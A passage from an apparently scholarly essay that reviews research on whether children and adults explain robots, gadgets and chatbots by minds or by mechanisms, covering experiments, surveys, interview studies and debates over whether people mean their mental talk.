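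The adult's questions had a clearer effect. After a child had answered freely, the adult asked about details the child had left out, such as what the robot did on the rug or whether it always turned. The children then gave purely technological explanations in 19 of 22 cases and purely psychological ones in none. The adult had not taught them to explain the robot this way, but questions about when it turned invited answers about turning. The same children could evidently give either kind of explanation, and the questions influenced which they gave, as they do when adults explain one another.

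Mioduser and Levy (2010), in *Making Sense by Building Sense*, report how these six children explained robots they had just programmed themselves. Here harder tasks brought more technological explanations instead of fewer. The children did not need a complete grasp of a program to explain the robot mechanistically. Their most complex programs had four pairs of conditions and actions, but their explanations usually covered about two. However, the children always watched a demonstration before they programmed anything of similar difficulty, and Mioduser and Levy acknowledge that the difference may partly reflect what the children had learned in the meantime.

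In *Kindergarten Children's Perceptions of "Anthropomorphic Artifacts" with Adaptive Behavior*, Kuperman and Mioduser (2012) repeated the comparison with ten children and counted statements instead of whole explanations. They counted a statement as human-like if it explained the robot by intentions, feelings or human-like actions. The table gives the share of human-like statements while the children watched a robot and while they programmed one. A routine is a stored series of actions, such as a dance the robot performs after scoring a goal.

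| Task | Watching | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| One rule | 21 of 44 (48%) | 55 of 153 (36%) |
| One rule and a routine | 19 of 41 (46%) | 60 of 163 (37%) |
| Two rules | 14 of 22 (64%) | 79 of 261 (30%) |
| All tasks | 54 of 107 (50%) | 194 of 577 (34%) |

The paper's headline result contradicts these figures. In the text, Kuperman and Mioduser write that the children made 107 human-like statements (16 percent) and 577 technological ones (84 percent). Their tables add up to 248 human-like statements (36 percent) and 436 technological ones (64 percent). Since 107 and 577 are also the total numbers of statements made while watching and while programming, the researchers probably copied the wrong totals. The children still used more technological than human-like language, but the difference was much smaller than in the headline result.

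The largest gap, 64 percent against 30, is also the least certain, because the children made only 22 relevant statements while watching the hardest task. The two activities also had different stories. In the two-rule task that the children watched, the robot was at the seashore and went to find a parasol whenever someone took off its hat, a story that strongly encouraged children to say the robot was hot. In the one they programmed, the robot had to cross a winding bridge.

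Children who used human-like language about the robot did not always see it as a creature. One child said "I have left the maze" when the robot succeeded, then explained that he or she had directed it. Hebrew has no neutral pronoun like "it", so calling the robot "he" doesn't show that a child saw it as a creature either. These children attended an experimental kindergarten that had taught technological thinking for five years, so other children might talk about robots differently.

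In both of these groups, every child watched and programmed. Spektor-Precel and Mioduser (2015), in *5-7 Year Old Children's Conceptions of Behaving Artifacts*, instead randomly divided 24 children into builders, who programmed the robot, and watchers, who saw it perform but never saw the programming screen. Before and after the sessions, the researchers tested how well the children understood people's minds and what makes robots act. In one test, a boy sets his robot to go forward, but it goes backward. Children passed if they said, for example, that the boy had set it wrongly, but not if they said that the robot wanted to go backward.

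Both groups improved, and overall the builders did not clearly improve more than the watchers. Every group used the robot, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests twice. The researchers studied the language of only four children closely, one builder and one watcher of each age. The two watchers mixed psychological and technological language more than the two builders did, which fits the earlier results but adds little support for them.

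Programming a robot seems to make children somewhat more likely to explain it mechanistically, but it is unclear which part of programming has this effect. A child who programs a robot also learns its rules, can predict what it will do, and spends the session talking about commands. To separate the effect of writing a program from the effect of knowing how it works, researchers would need a group of children who study a finished program without writing it, and none of these experiments had one.

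### Machines that are hard to predict

If children turn to wants and fears when a robot becomes too complicated, adults may do something similar when a machine surprises them. This is one prediction of the three-factor theory that Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed in *On Seeing Human* (2007). The theory is meant to explain why anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to nonhuman things, varies so much between people and situations.

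One factor is knowledge. People know more about themselves and other people than about most other things, so this knowledge comes to mind first when they meet something unfamiliar. They rely on it less as they learn about the thing itself, which would explain why young children anthropomorphize animals more than adults do. Resemblance to a person makes them rely on it more. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* reports that Epley thinks eyes or a voice can be enough to make an object remind them of people.

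Another factor is the wish to understand, predict and control events. Someone who urgently wants to make sense of a machine will use whatever they know, including what they know about people. The last factor is the need for company. Lonely people are more likely than others to describe their pets and gadgets as humanlike.

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested the part of the theory that concerns prediction and control, beginning with computers that malfunction. Earlier research found that 79 percent of people scold their computers and 73 percent curse at them. Among 49 students, those whose computers broke down more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). Among 63 others, those with more breakdowns were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have beliefs and desires (a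 correlation of 0.34).

Someone whose computer often breaks down may also be less skilled with computers or have an older one, so Waytz and colleagues next varied the predictability themselves. They described 30 gadgets to 32 people. One gadget was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. In the predictable version, the owner can program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of her when she presses snooze. In the unpredictable version, it does one or the other unpredictably. Participants rated how much each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, and the researchers told them to take these words literally.

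Participants' ratings of whether the gadgets had minds averaged 2.02 for unpredictable gadgets and 1.69 for predictable ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the unpredictable gadgets as less attractive and less efficient, so they were not simply giving them higher ratings for everything. Both averages are close to the bottom of the scale, so participants mostly denied that the gadgets had minds, but slightly less firmly when the gadgets were unpredictable.

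Only the description of Clocky as predictable mentions that somebody programs it. If the descriptions of the other gadgets followed the same pattern, part of the difference may have come from reminding people that the gadgets follow instructions, rather than from predictability itself.

Another 23 people rated gadgets like these on a scale from 1 to 5 while in a brain scanner. The gap was larger, at 2.73 against 1.58. However, they were asked only how far each gadget had "a mind of its own", which in everyday English can also mean that it won't do what its user wants. People who knew that a gadget was unpredictable could agree with this without thinking it had a mind.

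Waytz and colleagues answer that the brain scans point to more than a figure of speech. Unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in a lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex, one of the mentalizing regions. But the researchers acknowledge that this region also responds to rewards and failed predictions. One would expect an unpredictable gadget to bring failed predictions to mind, so the scans do not settle the question.

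In a further experiment, 55 museum visitors typed ten yes-or-no questions to a robot called Asimo, which answered in random order but said yes five times to some visitors, eight times to others and twice to the rest. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings of its mind averaged 1.87, 1.57 and 1.26, respectively. Ratings were significantly higher for evenly divided answers than for the other two patterns combined, but not significantly higher than for mostly yes answers alone. Predictability may not be the whole explanation either, because a robot that divides its answers evenly can seem to be considering each question, whereas one that nearly always says no does not seem to be listening.

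Two other experiments in the series fit the theory better. In one, people anthropomorphized more when Waytz and colleagues rewarded them for accurate predictions. In the other, anthropomorphizing something made it seem easier to predict and understand. These results and the children's explanations make it fairly likely that people use mental language partly to cope with machines they cannot otherwise understand. Consistent with this, Lebrun and colleagues found that people looked for a robot's motives when it made an oddly generous offer.

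Predictability cannot be the main reason why people explain machines and people differently, though. Friends are often easy to predict, and we still explain them by what they want. When Waytz and colleagues asked 39 people whether predictable or unpredictable movement was more typical of humans, 24 chose predictable movement. Predictability seems to remove one reason for explaining a nonhuman thing by a mind. But the researchers note that unpredictability isn't enough to prompt such an explanation, because the thing must also be able to bring a person to mind. Dice are unpredictable, for example, and hardly anyone credits them with intentions.

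### Feeling that one understands a judge

People may also explain machines differently because they cannot put themselves in a machine's place. To study this, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, in *The Human Black-Box* (2022), asked people how well they understood how a decision was made. In one experiment, either a judge or an algorithm assessed how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. Other experiments compared algorithms with a recruiter assessing video interviews and a radiologist examining scans. Each experiment had about 400 online participants.

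Half of the participants rated their understanding straight away, on a scale from 1 to 7. The others first had to explain in detail how the person or algorithm reached the decision. This is a standard way to test for the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they know how something works until they try to explain it.

| Who decides | Rated straight away | Rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|
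| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm in the judge's place | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm in the recruiter's place | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm in the radiologist's place | 3.17 | 2.61 |

At first, people were much more confident that they understood the human than the algorithm, but most of that gap disappeared once they had to explain. For the judge, it fell from 1.39 points to 0.19. People still felt they understood the recruiter better than the algorithm, by 0.80 points.

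Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the extra confidence to projection, which means using one's own mind to judge what goes on in another. People who have an idea of how they would assess a defendant assume that a judge does it in much the same way, but they assume this less readily of an algorithm. To test this, the researchers told some participants that ordinary people find such assessments easy and told others that ordinary people find them very difficult. This changed how well participants thought they understood their own way of deciding.

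Hearing that the task was easy or hard also changed how well participants thought they understood the judge. Everyone in this experiment rated their understanding before and after explaining, so the size of the drop shows how inflated the first rating was. For the judge, the drop averaged 1.38 points among people who had heard that the task was easy and 0.48 among those who had heard that it was hard. For the algorithm, the drops were 0.72 and 0.91, which do not differ significantly. Before explaining anything, participants' ratings of how well they understood their own decisions correlated at 0.76 with their ratings for the judge's and at 0.48 with their ratings for the algorithm's. The second correlation is also far from zero, perhaps because some people project onto algorithms as well, or because some simply give high ratings to everything.

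In another test, participants first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist or from an algorithm. This reduced the drop for the radiologist from 1.06 points to 0.36 but did not significantly change the drop for the algorithm, presumably because people already considered it unlike themselves. Projection predicts this result, but many participants probably wrote about medical school, and remembering that they never went could also lower their confidence without changing how they imagine the radiologist's mind.

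Bonezzi and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood a decision, not how often they explained it by beliefs and desires, but their results still bear on why mental explanations of machines are less common. After trying to explain the decision, participants rated their understanding of the algorithm even lower than their understanding of the human, so they probably had no mechanistic explanation ready that might have replaced a mental one. They seem to have lacked a sense of how they would do the algorithm's task themselves, which is what one would expect if, as Gordon and Goldman hold, people understand others by simulating them.

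People should be more likely to explain an algorithm by a mind when nobody can follow it, because it is puzzling, but also less likely, because it is unlike a person. No experiment described here varies both predictability and likeness to a person at once, so it is not known which effect is stronger.

### Learning how a language model works

None of the adults in these experiments learned how a machine works inside. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the effect of such knowledge in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024, they showed videos about large language models to American adults without specialized knowledge of AI. The three videos were based on Dennett's stances, and each lasted less than five minutes. One presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented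 them as tools and explained what they are good for, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. A further group watched no video.

The 470 participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Only the companion video changed the ratings, raising them to an average of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other three groups combined. People who watched the machine video did not give lower ratings than people who watched nothing, which is evidence against the idea that learning about a mechanism makes people less likely to see a mind in it.

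The researchers sorted the capacities into three sets based on how people's ratings correlated. Cognitive capacities, such as knowing and remembering, received an average rating of 5.00 after the companion video and 4.47 in the other groups. Emotional capacities, which included intentions and free will as well as feelings, averaged 2.15 after the companion video, compared with 1.62 in the other groups. Ratings of physiological capacities, such as feeling tired, stayed close to 1 in every group. The companion video mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but its effect remained when the researchers excluded those five.

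Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 people and ten of the capacities, and the videos had the same effects. These participants rated the models' cognitive capacities somewhat lower than the earlier ones had (5.22 versus 5.58), regardless of which video they saw.

The machine video did make people more confident that they could get language models to do what they wanted. In the later experiment, participants answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious language model called Theta, which contradicted itself in half of its responses. When Theta contradicted itself, participants gave the same answer as it did 62 percent of the time on average, but those who had watched the machine video did so only 57 percent of the time. The video evidently made them warier of bad answers without making them attribute less of a mind to the model.

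Knowledge of a mechanism may still make a difference. Five minutes is very little time, and the people who watched no video presumably already knew that a language model is a computer program. Ratings of emotional and physiological capacities were already so low that they could hardly fall. Ratings of cognitive capacities had more room to fall, but anyone would expect a machine to have some of these capacities, such as doing computations. Somebody who knows exactly how a calculator works will still say that it computes. The experiment also measured which capacities people attribute to language models, not how they explain the models' answers, and someone could believe that a model has intentions without citing them to explain what it says.

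Experience with Theta lowered some ratings. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already answered questions with Theta rated language models' cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who had not. The difference was similar among people who had watched the tool video. This is compatible with the finding that people attribute more of a mind to computers that malfunction, because a machine that makes mistakes may seem both less intelligent and more willful.

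The children with the Lego robot also learned a mechanism, and it did seem to affect how they explained what the robot did. The important difference may be that they could use the mechanism to predict the robot's behavior. A child who knows that the robot turns on dark surfaces can say what it will do at the edge of the rug, but knowing that a language model produces text by predicting words doesn't let an adult, or even an engineer, work out what it will produce next. Knowing a mechanism may displace a mental explanation only when people can use the mechanism to explain the behavior they see, as McCarthy's thermostat example suggested. The children had also written the robot's rules themselves, so this comparison leaves open how much of the effect came from doing so.

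### Mechanistic explanations of people

People are a useful test of what mechanistic knowledge does by itself, because we don't build our friends or think of them as an alien kind of thing. In *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Mechanism* (2007), the philosophers Eddy Nahmias, D. Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran asked people to imagine that scientists had discovered the complete causes of everyone's decisions. The causes were chemical reactions and neural processes in the brain in one version, and thoughts, desires and plans in the other. In both versions, these causes made each decision certain to happen and resulted from earlier events going back to before the person was born.

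Participants were more willing to say that people act freely and deserve praise or blame when thoughts, desires and plans caused their decisions than when neural processes did. The decisions were equally determined in both versions, so determinism alone cannot explain the difference. Describing people mechanistically seems to have made them look less like agents.

To explain results like these, Nahmias and Dylan Murray later suggested that many people who hear that a decision has a complete set of prior causes conclude that the person's wants and beliefs make no difference to what she does. Murray and Nahmias called this "bypassing". In their experiments, people who denied that anyone in such a world is free also tended to agree that wants and beliefs make no difference. That conclusion is a mistake, at least if wants and beliefs consist of the neural processes, as Lewis thought. David Rose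 and Shaun Nichols analyzed the same sort of answers and argued that people reason in the opposite order, first deciding that nobody in such a world is free and then concluding that wants make no difference.

These experiments measured judgments about freedom and responsibility, not how people explain actions. Someone may think that a thief whose act was completely caused by processes in his brain is not to blame, and still say that he took the bag because he wanted the money. The results show that mechanistic descriptions can weaken one part of folk psychology when they are applied to people, but not that people would stop explaining actions by reasons.

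In *Social Cognition Unbound* (2010), Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo, who proposed the three-factor theory, discuss anthropomorphism alongside its opposite, dehumanization, which means denying human characteristics to people. If feeling close to others or needing to understand them leads people to see minds, then distance and indifference might lead them to overlook minds. On this view, people can explain someone's behavior by his mind less often than usual without having learned anything about his brain.

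Language models may offer people another mechanistic way to describe themselves. Capraro's *LLMorphism* (2026) defines the term as the biased belief that human thinking works like a large language model. For most of history, only people produced fluent and sensible language, so it was good evidence of a human mind. Capraro thinks that, now that machines produce it too, some people will infer that if language models can talk like us, perhaps we think like them. The conclusion does not follow, because different processes can produce similar sentences.

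Capraro suggests two ways the belief could spread. People may notice that language models resemble them in language and assume other similarities, for example that people also only continue patterns. Or they may start to describe their own thoughts with words such as "prompt", "training data" and "next-token prediction". People have borrowed from technology in this way before, comparing the mind to hydraulic machinery and to a computer. Capraro accepts some comparisons with language models, since people do predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. The bias is treating these similarities as a complete account of human thinking.

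The belief would differ from dehumanization because it need not involve contempt and can apply to oneself. Capraro still worries that if people come to regard an action as output produced by earlier input, they may stop asking what the person intended and whether she had good reasons.

There is no direct evidence yet that many people hold this belief or that it has these effects, and Capraro presents them as hypotheses. Frequent users of language models might come to see themselves in the same terms, or might become more aware of the differences. Capraro proposes developing a questionnaire and then testing whether exposure to language models makes people describe human thinking as working like one. Researchers would have to word the questions carefully, because someone who says she answered an email "on autocomplete" may only mean that she was tired, just as someone who says her laptop hates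 her usually does not believe it.

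## Surveys and everyday talk about chatbots and other machines in use

The experiments described so far mostly asked people about machines they had never used or had encountered for only a few minutes. But many people talk to a chatbot often and have had time to form a view of it. Researchers have asked people directly whether chatbots have minds and have also listened to how people talk about them, which can give a different impression.

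### What adults say in surveys

In a 2024 survey of 300 US residents by Colombatto and Fleming, most participants were willing to attribute some possibility of consciousness, meaning experiences of their own, to large language models. A person can do that while thinking the models are probably not conscious. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, for example, participants rated ChatGPT on a scale from 1 (it "clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 (it clearly does). Someone who answers 10 has allowed some possibility of consciousness but thinks it unlikely. Two accounts of the survey overstate its result. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) cites it as evidence that most participants claimed ChatGPT was conscious, and Live Science's headline, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have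 'conscious experiences'*, makes much the same claim.

In the 2024 survey, people who attributed more consciousness to the models also attributed more of the mental states that go with having experiences, so the answers were not random. But according to Live Science, the researchers concluded that people without training do not understand consciousness as a psychologist or neuroscientist would. People who used tools like ChatGPT more often were more likely to attribute some consciousness to them. Talking to a chatbot may make it seem conscious, or people who already find it lifelike may talk to it more.

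Fewer people say yes to a more demanding question. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, mention a 2023 survey in which one in five US adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, or able to feel. People may also have different machines in mind when they answer. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked US adults what technology they think of first when they think of AI (*Americans and AI 2026*). Chatbots came first for 29 percent, and robots and science fiction for 8 percent. Someone picturing a film robot may answer a question about AI and feelings differently from someone picturing a program that drafts emails.

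People rate chatbots higher on thinking than on feeling. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 online participants about chatbots' minds as part of *Who's Sorry Now*, a study of how people react when chatbots apologize for mistakes. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave an average of 3.77 to abilities such as thinking, remembering, planning and telling right from wrong, and 2.39 to a set that included consciousness, emotions, free will, intentions, beliefs and desires. The researchers call both averages moderate, but both are below the scale's midpoint of 4.

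Beliefs and desires, which mental explanations cite, are both in the lower-rated set. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, too, ratings of intentions went with ratings of feelings. So people may be fairly willing to say a chatbot knows something and much less willing to say it wants something. The wording probably matters, however, because "making plans and pursuing goals" is in the higher-rated set and "intentions" is in the lower one, although the two are close in meaning. Ashktorab and colleagues also report only the average for each set, so beliefs may have scored higher than emotions.

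The researchers asked participants to explain their ratings in their own words. In 65.82 percent of the answers about consciousness, emotions, desires and the like, people stressed what chatbots lack. One wrote that chatbots "do not think, just spit out info". Only 3.06 percent described chatbots as humanlike, and another 6.12 percent as humanlike in some ways. These percentages fit a total of 196 answers (129 of 196 is 65.82 percent) and cannot be shares of 162. The researchers recruited 195 people before excluding the pilot group and those who answered carelessly, so the figures probably include some of the excluded people.

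Participants gave chatbots middling ratings for thinking, planning and remembering, but when they explained these ratings, about two thirds described chatbots in mechanistic terms, for example as programs that process information. Many people evidently see no conflict between saying that a chatbot can think to some extent and saying that it is only a program. A person's ratings and written answers could also differ so much that either alone would be misleading. One participant gave chatbots 5.43 for consciousness, desires and the like, far above average, but described them as powerful tools that need human oversight.

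Participants generally preferred apologies that explained how the mistake had come about, such as one in which the chatbot said that it generates responses from patterns in its training data. But when the chatbot had recommended nursing or teaching to a girl because of her sex, they favored an apology that acknowledged the harm, and when it had invented a source, they had no clear preference. The explanations were also not purely mechanistic, since one began with "my biased assumption". The general preference for them therefore may not mean that people want mechanistic explanations from a machine.

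People also judge a chatbot by how it talks. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which a language model seemed more conscious when it reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotion, while apparent knowledge mattered less. The same remark could make a model seem more conscious to some people and less conscious to others. An average rating can hide such disagreement, as it did with some of the pictures of the robot iCub.

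### Children judging Alexa, Roomba and Nao

Children who grow up with talking speakers and robot vacuum cleaners might see minds in them more readily than adults do. Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, interviewed 127 American children aged 4 to 11. The children watched short videos of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa answering questions, a Roomba vacuuming a bedroom, and the robot Nao reciting lines from a film. Most already knew Alexa and Roomba, but only about one in nine knew Nao.

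The researchers asked whether each machine had feelings "like happy and sad", could think, could feel pain, and so on. A child who said yes then chose between "a little bit", "a medium amount" and "a lot", which gave a score from 0 to 3. They also asked whether it was okay to hit the machine or yell at it. In another part of the interview, the researchers told the children that somebody had programmed the machine to do one thing, such as cleaning the bedroom and not the living room. The children said whether the machine did this on purpose or by accident, and whether it could choose to do something else or had to do it.

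| | Alexa | Roomba | Nao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental abilities, such as thinking (0–3) | 1.06 | 0.66 | 1.19 |
| How wrong it is to mistreat it (0–3) | 1.95 | 1.84 | 1.92 |
| Did the programmed task on purpose | 68% | 72% | 69% |
| Could choose to do something else | 58% | 57% | 54% |

Like the adults, the children gave higher ratings to thinking than to feeling. Nao averaged 0.83 for experiences such as pain, hunger and fear, and Roomba 0.35. Both kinds of rating fell with age, and ratings of mental abilities dropped by about 0.16 points a year. Older children had used more of these technologies, but Flanagan and colleagues found that using them had no significant effect in itself.

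The differences between the machines are less certain, because the researchers grouped the questions separately for each machine, based on which of the children's answers tended to go together. Roomba's score for mental abilities combines the questions about thinking and knowing good from bad. Alexa's score also includes getting upset, because children who said Alexa could think tended to say it could get upset too. The children separated thinking from feeling less clearly for Alexa than adults do for chatbots.

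The answers about programmed actions show that a mental word can mislead. Older children were more likely than younger ones to say that the machine did its task on purpose, but also more likely to say that it had to do it. That combination would be strange for a person, but the researchers suggest that "on purpose" may mean something closer to "by design" when people say it about a machine. If so, the older children said "on purpose" more often because they understood programming better. When Roomba or Nao hurt someone's toe, hardly any children said it was on purpose (4 of 121 for Roomba and 8 of 119 for Nao).

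The children's view that it is wrong to hit these machines is also ambiguous. They thought hitting any of the three was about equally wrong, although they thought Nao had more feelings than Roomba. Some may have been worried about the machine, but others may have learned not to hit things that belong to their parents.

### A chatbot whose goals its users did not know

People answering a survey have to stop and consider whether a machine has a mind, which they don't do when they chat with one. Yun and colleagues came closer to everyday talk by letting 22 adults chat with a companion called Day for several weeks and then interviewing them about it. Day ran on commercial language models, and the researchers instructed it to present itself as a human, although the participants knew it was an AI.

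Day also had a strategy that the participants did not know about. In some weeks, it was instructed to explore each topic in depth and keep asking about it even if the person tried to avoid it. In others, it was instructed to follow the person's cues, change the subject often, "get bored", and want to learn new things about the person.

Half of the participants said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. One said it had "a mind of its own". When she complained, she said, ChatGPT just agreed with her, whereas Day would say that it was more curious about something else. She was using the phrase in its everyday sense, to describe a chatbot that did not always follow her lead. That sense of the phrase also made it hard to interpret the ratings Waytz and colleagues collected for unpredictable gadgets.

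In the interview, participants first reread their conversations and saw parts of other people's. The researchers then showed them what had guided Day, including a psychological profile of the participant, selected memories, and a list of goals for the next conversation. One woman had mentioned that she drinks coffee every day although she dislikes it, and one of Day's goals was to explore what this habit meant to her.

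All 22 participants saw their earlier conversations differently after this. When Day had seemed to take a hint, it had often just been following its strategy for that week. One participant called Day the "mastermind" of their conversations. Another would have preferred not to know, because he expected to keep looking for the tricks. But participants kept saying that Day "wanted depth" or "decided to move on", and 16 of the 22 still believed it had adapted to them.

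The researchers do not report how many participants kept using such language, or whether they used it less than before. The participants were young (24 on average) and joined through people they knew, and many studied or worked with technology. Still, the interviews are a rare record of how people talk about a familiar machine just after learning what was steering it.

The result is less surprising because the instructions participants learned about described Day in terms of goals, boredom and curiosity. Participants who said that Day wanted depth were repeating its design more or less accurately. Showing them the language model's weights or explaining how it predicts words would have better tested whether a mechanistic explanation replaces a mental one. The study shows that people don't give up mental language when they learn that somebody else chose the machine's goals.

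Participants' words were also a poor guide to how they regarded Day. One woman called Day "he" and said the two of them were competing over who worked for whom. But when she saw its strategy, she said it did not matter, since nobody has to know how a vacuum cleaner works to vacuum. She also compared talking to Day with using a calculator. Others felt more toward Day than their words suggested. One man was a curious and rather skeptical user who wondered what the program ran on, but he stopped telling Day absurd stories because it felt like being mean to someone.

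### How the people who build AI systems talk

The people who build chatbots also describe them as wanting things, so the habit is hard to put down to ignorance. Engineers give a language model much of its behavior by writing instructions in ordinary language, which means they use mental words to build the system as well as to describe it. Yun and colleagues, for example, literally told Day to get bored, and that instruction makes it change the subject.

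Technical books mix mental and mechanistic vocabulary. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook for graduate students, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define an agent without mentioning a mind, as something that acts, observes the effects, and uses this feedback to adjust how it acts. They also write that language models reason about our world and "talk just like we do". Language models are "memory-less functions" in one heading, while other headings concern introspection, knowing what you know, and agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. Some of these are established technical terms. In computer science, an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions is usually a program that stores data under those three labels. But the book also has a section on looking for beliefs inside language models and another on the case against thinking that they understand language, so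 van Duijn and colleagues evidently regard some questions about the minds of language models as open.

Other researchers mark the difference by adding "-like". *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) includes questions for language models that psychologists usually ask people, such as what they believe about God. One question is whether the model is an agent, with "belief-like and desire-like states that causally explain action in the standard way". This is close to Davidson's account of human action, except that "-like" leaves open whether the states are real beliefs and desires, though the paper's title uses "beliefs" without the suffix.

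Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, criticize experts who describe AI systems as understanding things or acting for reasons. Whether the systems do either is in dispute, so these experts assume what they ought to show. Grammar can also encourage anthropomorphism. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker, and readers may then expect it to have the other characteristics of speakers, such as meaning what it says. Freire and colleagues are right not to claim that such verbs cause anthropomorphism by themselves, since people also say that a clock says noon without thinking of it as a speaker.

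*Deanthropomorphising NLP* makes a similar complaint about both research papers and journalism. Its main example is LaMDA, a Google language model that one of the company's engineers publicly argued was sentient. The paper treats calling such a model conscious as part of a wider problem with humanlike language. Companies also have a commercial reason to use this language. Peters notes that the makers of Replika, a companion chatbot, advertise it as an empathetic friend that cares, but say on another page of their website that it is not sentient.

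The usual defense of describing chatbots in mental terms is that it helps predict what they do, as *Three frameworks for AI mentality* explains. Someone who treats ChatGPT as an assistant that aims to be helpful, honest and harmless, with beliefs and goals to match, can often predict how it will answer a question. One can go further, as Fodor did for people, and argue that the predictions succeed because the model really has such states. But the model may only be playing the part of a helpful assistant, in which case the predictions are about the character it plays.

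Critics and defenders partly have different audiences in mind. An engineer who writes that a model "believes" it has already saved a file can usually say what this stands for, such as a wrong entry in the record the model is working from. Colleagues will understand the shorthand, and it may help them find the fault, as McCarthy's talk of beliefs helped him when his heating failed. A newspaper reader can't work out what the word stands for. Descriptions do influence people, as Chen and colleagues' companion video showed, but the effect was small, so how people talk about AI is unlikely to be the main reason anyone sees a mind in it.

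Freire and colleagues accept that some mental descriptions of a system may be correct, but they recommend describing it by the particular capacities it has demonstrated. They propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence, which implies that it has goals but not humanlike intentions. Such a term may prevent some misunderstandings, but engineers would still have to describe which goal a system is pursuing and what information it is relying on. That would be hard without words much like "wants" and "believes".

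### Whether people mean what they say

Some writers have concluded from this talk that people believe machines have minds. Weizenbaum thought that users who credited his imitation psychiatrist with understanding were showing "powerful delusional thinking". Many later writers also hold that people easily come to believe, at least for a moment, that humanlike machines have feelings. They mention people who feel sorry for robots that stagger when kicked, or who take a robot out of the room before undressing. In one well-known case, a colonel called a test inhumane because it was blowing the legs off a mine-clearing robot.

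The philosopher Coghlan, whom Peters cites, suggests that these people may not believe this. A child who comforts a doll because it missed a trip to the playground is probably using her imagination, rather than being mistaken about the doll. A robot that cries and writhes requires less imagination because people can see signs of distress. The same is true of an expressive puppet or a cartoon character such as Donald Duck, and adults could respond to the robot as they do to these characters.

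Those who think people believe the robot has feelings have to explain why so many deny it when asked. They usually answer that the belief is unconscious. This is possible, since a man may be curt with his mother-in-law because he unconsciously believes she resents him, and sincerely deny that he believes it. But there should then be some evidence for the belief besides the behavior it is supposed to explain. If the only sign that the colonel believed the robot could suffer is that he wanted to stop the test, he could equally have pitied it as a theatergoer pities a character, without believing that it suffered.

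The comparison with puppets is strong for brief encounters with robots but weaker for long relationships with chatbots. A theatergoer knows that the play will end and does not reorganize her life around it. Peters describes a Belgian man who took his own life in 2023 after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot. He had offered to sacrifice himself if the chatbot would save the planet. Peters argues that the man must have believed the chatbot could understand his offer and keep a promise. This seems right, and such beliefs are clearly more than pretense, but a few extreme cases are weak evidence of what ordinary users believe.

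Most users are probably somewhere between playing along and believing that they are talking to a being. In *A pilot study of human–AI conversational interaction*, one participant wrote that "for a moment I felt like I was talking to a being", and that this was frightening. Someone merely playing along would have had no reason to be frightened, though the words "for a moment" suggest that the impression did not become a settled belief.

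Peters lists ten attitudes that the statement "the chatbot is conscious" may express. Some people may not mean it at all:

- A company may say it to attract customers.
- Someone answering a survey may say it because it seems to be the expected answer.
- A member of an online forum for Replika users may say it out of loyalty to the group.

Others take the idea more seriously without quite believing it. One user may imagine that the chatbot is conscious because this makes the conversation more enjoyable. Another may treat it as conscious in case it turns out to be. A third may sincerely say that it is conscious while her quick reactions suggest otherwise.

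The remaining four attitudes are full beliefs. Someone who knows nothing about AI may reasonably conclude from a fluent conversation that the chatbot is conscious, and change their mind after learning more. Others keep the belief despite the evidence because it comforts them. In the last two, the belief has become a delusion that damages the person's life, and in the more extreme one it is part of a fantastic story, for example about a godlike AI.

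These attitudes differ in whether people rely on the idea when they reason and make plans, whether they take it to be true, and whether they would give it up if they learned more. A single survey question cannot distinguish between them, and Peters notes that studies of whether people consider AI conscious have so far relied entirely on self-reports. One suggestion is to measure how quickly people associate chatbots with words such as "aware" or "unaware". This would help only partly, because a person might make the association quickly after seeing many advertisements for caring chatbots.

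*The Embodied Hijack* reports that, according to a systematic review, users consistently attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge lack them. If that is accurate, people commonly talk about a machine's mind without believing it has one. But, as Datteri objected, "attributing" a belief here may mean only using the word. Many of the people who talked with Day may have used mental words for something in the machine that is not mental, a possibility he also allows.

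Coghlan's doubts concern feelings. It is much less clear that people speak figuratively when they say a chatbot has a goal or remembers what they told it last week. Day's instructions contained a list of goals, and it stored notes on earlier conversations. A participant could believe that Day was literally trying to learn more about her and still be certain that it felt no curiosity. The survey ratings fit this reading fairly well, since people deny feelings to chatbots much more firmly than they deny memory or planning. Someone who calls a chatbot's goals real may therefore be making a claim about its program, and researchers who want to know whether she thinks it has a mind would have to ask what she means by a goal.

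## The dispute over whether automated decisions should be explained by reasons

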